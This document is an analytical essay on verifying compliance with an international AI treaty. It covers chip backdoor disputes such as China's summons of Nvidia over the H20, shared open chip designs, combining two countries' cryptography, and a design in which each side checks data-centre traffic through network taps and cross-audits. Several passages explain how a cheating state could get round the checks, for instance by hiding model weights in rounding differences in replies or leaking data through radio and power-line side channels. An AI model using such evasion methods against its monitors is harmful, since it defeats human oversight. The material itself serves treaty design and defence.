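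The inspections failed because a third country, the United States, changed its export rules, not because inspectors found a backdoor or Huawei threw them out. In an AI treaty the United States would be a party, and its export rules could just as easily stop an American company from showing a design to Chinese inspectors. The treaty would need an exemption, which either government could later withdraw, whereas nobody could withdraw an open-source design that thousands of people had already downloaded.

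The code was already confidential, and after 2021 the centre's annual reports were no longer published either, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The government has since replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Other countries that had relied on the board's findings would have had to manage without them.

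A more basic objection is that Britain's inspections mainly reassured Britain. In a treaty between rivals, each side would need its own inspectors with the same access, and other members would have to trust one of the two or send a third team. Confidential audit is therefore a reasonable way to check the parts that nobody will publish, but a poor substitute for publishing the rest. Baker and colleagues take a similar view of the hardware for secure boot and confidential computing, calling for open-source designs that experts have also vetted heavily.

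AI could at least relieve the staff shortage. The Huawei centre managed about one product evaluation per employee per year, whereas MacDonald and colleagues' agents scanned six pieces of open security code for less than $600. Each state could bring its own auditing model into a confidential centre on an offline computer. The company would then have to make sure the computer never left with the company's code on it.

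### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI accelerator, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and hand over relevant materials (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

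The regulator gave two reasons, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It said that American AI experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature, and that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had in fact introduced the Chip Security Act in May to detect smuggling of advanced chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, also proposed exploring location checks.

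Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and later expanded on this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia argues in the post that a built-in switch would help hackers. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and agrees to it.

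| Claim | Who made it | Evidence offered in public |
|---|---|---|
| Technology to track and disable Nvidia's chips is mature | The CAC, citing unnamed American experts | None in its statement |
| The H20 has backdoor risks | The CAC, which asked Nvidia to explain them | None in its statement |
| Nvidia's chips have no backdoors or kill switches | Nvidia | Its word |

Nvidia could know how to build a tracking function without having put one in the H20. Its denial is plausible, since a hidden switch would ruin its business worldwide if anyone found it. But the H20's design is closed, so outsiders can't confirm the denial, and nobody has publicly shown whether the chip contains a backdoor.

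Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some Chinese companies had to remove Micron's chips. Given its timing, the H20 summons may have been as much about trade politics as security. Either government could likewise raise a security concern about a treaty chip to gain leverage on another issue.

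### What has happened since

In August 2026 China admitted the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful accelerator than the H20, under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the buyers were ByteDance and Tencent, though most of the chips they may buy under American licences must stay outside mainland China. The H200's design is as closed as the H20's, so China evidently did not require Nvidia to publish it.

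The Chip Security Act would allow a chip's location to be checked through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

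On 30 November Nvidia went further on its own. It will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

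Delays can reveal location because no signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server sends a question and gets the answer after t seconds, then

distance to the chip ≤ 300,000 × t / 2 kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The method also works only if the answer comes from that chip, which requires a secret key that nobody has copied.

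Fleet Intelligence weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in its blog post between hardware controls and optional software under the customer's control, because for a neocloud in Malaysia the software is now a condition of doing business with Nvidia. This doesn't vindicate the Chinese regulator, since Nvidia announced the software openly and its existence in 2026 is not evidence of a hidden circuit in the H20.

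The US is also considering tighter export limits. In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to use the annual defence bill to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Baker and colleagues suggest that good verification of how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries. That would give China access to chips in return for accepting verification hardware, and Nvidia a reason to build it.

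A location check is one of the simplest things a verification chip could do, and China objected before any law required one. The obvious reason is that the check would apply to chips in China and serve an American policy that China opposes. A treaty chip would be in both countries' data centres and enforce rules that both had accepted. The H20 dispute is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse a treaty chip, but good evidence that it would not trust an American company's assurances about what a chip contains.

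Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in key confidential positions could use domestic chips and operating systems instead. This advice implies that China would want at least a share in designing and making any chip placed beside its most sensitive computers, although the ministry was not discussing treaty verification.

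### RISC-V and the question of neutrality

OpenTitan's processor core and Keystone both use RISC-V, an open standard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone may design a chip that follows the standard without paying for a licence, and many Chinese projects use it. In 2020 the organisation that maintains RISC-V moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland because foreign members worried that American trade policy might disrupt their work.

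After the RISC-V standards body moved to Switzerland, senior members of Congress from both parties still urged the Biden administration in October 2023 to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. Restrictions could not withdraw a standard that is already public, but they could prevent Google's engineers from working with Chinese engineers on a shared verification chip. American companies remain subject to American law even though the standards body is Swiss.

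Chinese researchers have their own open designs, such as Penglai, an enclave system for RISC-V from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Like Keystone, Penglai relies on a small trusted monitor. One version also adds circuits to the processor so that one machine can run thousands of enclaves, far more than Keystone allows or a treaty would need. Penglai matters for a treaty mainly because it shows that Chinese engineers have the skills to review a Western enclave design and propose an alternative.

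OpenTitan is not neutral if a neutral design is one that both American and Chinese officials would install without hesitation. American officials could read all of Penglai's published code but would probably still hesitate to install it in American data centres on the advice of a Shanghai university. Chinese officials have the same reasons to hesitate over OpenTitan, which Google started and a British non-profit maintains, and whose first chip comes from a Taiwanese company.

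The licence is neutral enough, because it lets China copy and change the design, but control over the official version is not neutral. Maintainers decide which changes to accept and hear about flaws first. MacDonald and colleagues, for example, withheld the details of the bugs they found in Earl Grey from the public. This is normal and responsible for a commercial product, but with a treaty chip, engineers in California and Cambridge would know about weaknesses in Chinese data centres before the Chinese government did.

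Two states could deal with this by making a separate copy of OpenTitan for the treaty. They would freeze one version, require both states' approval for every change, and send every bug report to both at the same time. They would lose some of the benefit of Google's continuing work, because each improvement to the commercial version would need a new joint review before they could adopt it. That seems acceptable, because starting again with a design from a neutral country would take years, and the new design would not have had OpenTitan's testing.

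### Two countries' cryptography in one device

Even a jointly controlled chip needs cryptographic standards, and countries do not fully trust each other's. China has its own standards for signatures (SM2), hashes (SM3) and encryption (SM4), and Russia has the GOST family. This distrust has some basis. In 2014 NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator that many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency designed with a backdoor.

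A prototype for tracking nuclear warheads offers a compromise. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a system in which the United States and Russia could exchange information about their warheads without revealing where each one is:

1. When a state moves or dismantles a warhead, it adds a secret record to its own inventory.
2. It sends the other state a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the record. Each commitment is linked to the previous one, so the state can't rewrite the warhead's history later.
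3. It attaches a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that the record follows the treaty's rules. The proof does not reveal the record.
4. From time to time the other state asks to see selected records and checks them against the old commitments.

The system uses an American hash function from the SHA family together with a Russian one from the GOST family. The simplest way to combine two hash functions is to put their outputs side by side:

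C(x) = SHA(x) ‖ GOST(x)

A cheater can replace record x with a false record y that has the same fingerprint only if both SHA(x) = SHA(y) and GOST(x) = GOST(y). A secret weakness in one function is not enough, so each state needs to trust only its own standard.

The same idea would work for firmware on an American-Chinese verification chip. If the firmware were "abc", its SHA-256 fingerprint would begin with ba7816bf and its SM3 fingerprint with 66c7f0f4. The attestation would contain both fingerprints, which adds only 32 bytes. The chip could also sign each attestation twice, once under each country's standard, and verifiers would reject any attestation without two valid signatures.

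To protect a secret, the chip should encrypt it with one country's cipher and then encrypt the result with the other's, using unrelated keys. An eavesdropper would then have to get through both layers. Two side-by-side fingerprints would not give this protection, because if one leaked something about the record, the other could not undo the leak.

Perry's code is open source and includes a version of a GOST hash function for generating the proofs. But the prototype is an American proposal about what Russia might accept. Perry names only American government bodies as having been consulted, and the developers demonstrated the system to the State Department in 2023. The system also relies on each state to fill in its own inventory truthfully, much as an enclave relies on the records that the prover supplies.

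Adding Chinese cryptographic standards to OpenTitan would take some engineering. Earl Grey's hash circuits implement American standards, so SM3 would have to run in firmware, which is slower, until a later chip had a circuit for it. The boot code in ROM accepts only the signature types its designers chose, and nobody can add SM2 to chips already made. On those chips, the small bootloader the two states would sign jointly could check an SM2 signature on everything it loaded. China would still have to trust the American standards for the earlier boot stages.

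## A design that needs no chip trusted by both sides

Even if two states shared control of a chip's keys and cryptography, each would still depend on silicon that the other might have altered. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) urges researchers to give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies AI risk. In the paper's design, each state would use processors that it alone trusts, and the two would check each other's results. The only parts both would have to trust are a few optical components with no logic in them.

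### Three arguments against a shared chip

Cankaya mainly argues that nobody can prove a chip has no backdoor. The draft mentions Trojans made only by altering a chip's doping, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronic systems. Even a clean chip would receive its data through optical transceivers, which contain complicated signal processors of their own.

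That is correct, but a treaty doesn't need proof. Cankaya's own system relies on deterrence, on the assumption that a state that wants to hide its cheating will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of detection > expected gain

The same reasoning applies to a shared chip. A state that planted a Trojan would risk being caught later, because its rival could open a few chips every year and inspect them with better and better microscopes. Deterrence is less reassuring to a prover that fears spying, because catching the spy years later would not undo the theft of its model weights.

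Cankaya also cites three decades of failed attempts to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no treaty ever required such a device.

The argument about time is more convincing. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. A new chip can't be ready that quickly. OpenTitan took almost three years to get from a frozen design to laptops, and a treaty chip would also need joint reviews. But an agreement meant to last for decades could start with Cankaya's system and add a shared chip later.

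### Splitters, taps and hashes

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. For optical fibre, the simplest tap is a passive splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Inspectors can examine the glass under a microscope, or test a randomly chosen splitter in a laboratory. The system also uses data diodes, parts that let light travel in only one direction.

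The verifier's tap computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves the data centre and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself. Trust is divided as follows:

| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and data diodes | both | both inspect them |
| Tap that computes the hashes | verifier | the prover recomputes the hashes |
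| Forwarder for outgoing hashes | prover | the verifier compares its output with the original |
| Audit computers | each side trusts its own | the results have to agree |

The prover has a rival's device reading its traffic, so it needs to know that the tap sends out nothing else:

1. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every message.
2. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. If they match, the content of the messages has no room for a hidden signal.
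3. The tap could still signal through the timing or colour of its light. The prover's forwarder therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at fixed or random times.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the forwarder's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover has not changed the hashes.

The tap could still leak information one bit at a time through deliberate errors, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many errors to tolerate.

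The verifier has the opposite worry, that the prover will hide information in outgoing traffic. Network messages contain fields for padding or random numbers, which a cheating prover could fill with pieces of a secret. In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device, a component called an active warden overwrites these fields with new random numbers that both sides help generate. Each side sends a commitment to its own number before learning the other's, so neither can steer the result. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the digits differ. If the prover picks 1011 and the verifier 0110, the warden writes 1101.

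### Following one request

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot:

1. The question enters the data centre through a tapped fibre. An accelerator writes the reply, which leaves the same way.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks, without recognising where a reply begins or ends.
3. The hashes go out through the forwarder. Both sides store them and note when they arrived.
4. The prover checks the hashes, keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes represents.
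5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them through a data diode into a sealed audit room in the prover's building.
6. The prover supplies the original traffic, the model and its settings. At least three small computer clusters receive them. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.
7. Each cluster checks that the traffic produces the recorded hashes, then runs the model again to see whether it gives the same reply.
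8. Each cluster applies the agreed rules, for example that the model must be on an approved list.
9. If the clusters agree, a very short result leaves the room and both sides receive a copy.

A prover that can't produce the original traffic fails the audit. If the recomputed reply differs from the original, the two sides investigate, because the prover may have lied about the model or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ from each other, no result leaves the room and the two sides also investigate.

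Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya would therefore put a small trusted processor in charge of each fast chip. The processor sends the chip the question but withholds the recorded reply, so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. The processor then compares the chip's reply with the recorded one.

### What 3,000 clean checks mean

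If n random checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the share of violations is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the sampling formula for opened chips turned round. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Checks without a violation | Upper limit on violations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre, so auditing a large one takes little more work than auditing a small one. As with opened chips, the figures hold only if the prover cannot predict the sample and the audit detects every violation in it. They also cover only traffic that passed through a tap.

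Whether 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on the rule. Cankaya's example is a data centre with 200,000 accelerators that answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent would be 17 million requests a day. That is far too many for a rule against using AI to plan cyberattacks. For a limit on training, 0.1 per cent is small, because 200 accelerators that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 operations.

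Cankaya's backup plan would replace the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data. A published system took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to 0.028 per cent. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many accelerators. The estimate assumes that a trend measured on fairly small models continues. The proofs also do not yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding errors exactly.

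### Smuggling a model out in ordinary replies

Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A rerun that adds numbers in a different order may produce a slightly different reply even when the prover is honest. If auditors accept such differences, a prover can hide data in them.

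Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits for each token, a word or part of a word. With 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, it comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the prover controls every reply. It is still serious, because taps at the edge of a data centre do not reveal a secret training run inside it. They are only meant to keep the results from getting out.

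The remedy is to repeat the calculation exactly, which would require the prover to record the type of accelerator, the precise weights, how it divided the model between chips, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition with Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

In LessWrong comments reproduced in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader objected that a single software component with unrepeatable results would prevent a match, and that freezing everything would make monitored data centres slow and expensive. Cankaya replied that most software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. Cankaya has suggested first checking how models are run, and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking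 training are ready. This would leave a large gap in a treaty whose main purpose is to limit training.

Other objections concerned false alarms. Checking a model against an approved list gives a clear answer, but Cankaya would also use AI agents to judge whether a reply broke a rule on forbidden uses. These agents will sometimes be wrong, and a cheating party could hide violations among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya acknowledges that a failed check could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and leaves future negotiators to decide how to tell these apart.

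### What taps leave open

Taps cannot find undeclared data centres. Cankaya calls this an important problem but leaves it out of the design. Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate task, for which states could use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. A guarantee processor built into every accelerator at the factory would have an advantage over taps here, because it could stop the accelerator from working when its licence expired, even in an undeclared data centre.

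The system also requires guarding buildings instead of inspecting silicon. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic, and a similar interruption would do more harm to a system that depends on guards.

A prover might also send data past the taps by radio, through power lines or as sound. In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, Cankaya examines how to block these routes. He thinks shielding, filters and jamming could keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. The audit room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could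 matter. The room might be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

The cost of taps depends on where they go. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the parts for tapping a data centre's outside connections would cost $885,000 even if traffic were 100 times the expected level. That is about 0.01 per cent of the price of xAI's $9.3 billion Colossus 1 cluster. Taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of that price and could only sample the traffic.

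Nobody has yet shown that passive splitters work reliably on the fastest of these links. Splitters don't work on copper, which connects the accelerators in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, so a tap there would need the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation. The gap in what taps can observe is larger for Google's chips, because more than 9,000 can work together in one pod. At 10^15 operations a second each, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about four months without sending anything through a tap between pods.

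Finally, each side needs processors that it trusts. *If you can't trust then verify*, another account of the design, assumes that each side would feel safe enough with its own domestic chips. That is plausible for the United States and China, at least for the small processors that compute and compare hashes. But Cankaya would distrust any chip made or assembled outside the country that relies on it, and many American companies have their chips made in Taiwan. The estimate for the tap also assumes an American FPGA, which China would have to replace. A smaller country without a chip factory would have to rely on an ally.

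### Prototypes and a jointly verified data centre

No complete hardware version of the gateway appears to exist. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Several of the parts are already in use. The German stock exchange has 60 devices that copy and time-stamp trading data, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable switch. But the warden was designed for a single owner, so it does not test the cross-checking between rivals.

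Amodo Design, a hardware company, is working on taps and recomputation. According to the summary of its progress report in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the algorithms have advanced considerably, but work on installing taps, physical security and securing the audit computers is not on track. Nobody has yet tried to break the recomputation system. The open-source project *Fides* offers a software testbed for a tap that hashes traffic, so outsiders can experiment without buying hardware.

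*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a related plan in which states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate, mutually verified data centre to run confidential checks. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

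A single shared centre would be easier to guard than an audit room in every building, but the prover's data would have to travel to it, and Cankaya would prefer that even encrypted secrets stay at the prover's site. Both sides would also have to accept the centre's computers. Cankaya's method could help with this, because the centre could contain separate clusters that check each other instead of one that everybody trusts.

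The plans also differ on training spread across several sites. Harack and colleagues assume it will become practical, so even small data centres need monitoring. Cankaya expects very large clusters to make it mostly unnecessary, and would otherwise sample the links between sites. The first assumption is safer for a treaty, because if inspectors watched only large sites, a prover would have a strong reason to use many small ones.

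### Open designs for each side's own devices

Cankaya's system does not require any state to trust a chip on the grounds that its design is public. Cankaya and colleagues say that transparent designs and supply chains would add further protection, but the system does not rely on them. Cankaya's study of taps lists open-source designs among the prover's possible safeguards, since the prover could read the design of the verifier's tap and take a sample apart.

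Open designs would be more useful as a cheap starting point for each side's own devices. China could take OpenTitan's published logic, add its own memories, noise source and cryptography, and make the chip in a Chinese factory. The United States could do the same at home. The closed parts that cause problems in a shared chip would matter much less, because each state would supply its own. Neither would have to show the other that its chip matched the published files, although each would still want to check its own factory's work.

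The tap needs a faster circuit than OpenTitan, but an open chip could hold the tap's keys and sign the hashes. A core such as CHERIoT-Ibex could run the small processor that compares replies in the audit room. Some of the circuits could be simpler still. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design that checks an untrusted processor's results before releasing them. An FPGA prototype of its checking circuit needed 3,543 lines of hardware code, less than 1 per cent of OpenTitan's 500,000.

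| Audit question | Tap-based system |
|---|---|
| Openness | Public descriptions of the system, but no finished hardware design. Each side could keep its own processors secret. |
| Correctness | Simple taps, but complicated audit computers. No serious attempt to break the whole system. |
| Fabrication match | Each side checks its own processors, and both inspect the optical parts. |
| Physical protection | Depends on guards, sensors and sealed rooms. |
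| Binding | Covers everything that crosses a tapped cable, but not work that stays inside or data that leaves another way. |

The one serious drawback of sharing a design is that a flaw in a common part would weaken the cross-checks, as it would between OpenTitan and Caliptra. Cankaya wants the audit computers to come from different suppliers and share little code. The states could start from different open designs, for example an OpenTitan-based processor for one cluster and a Chinese RISC-V design for another. This would save less money than sharing one design, because engineers would have to review each design separately.
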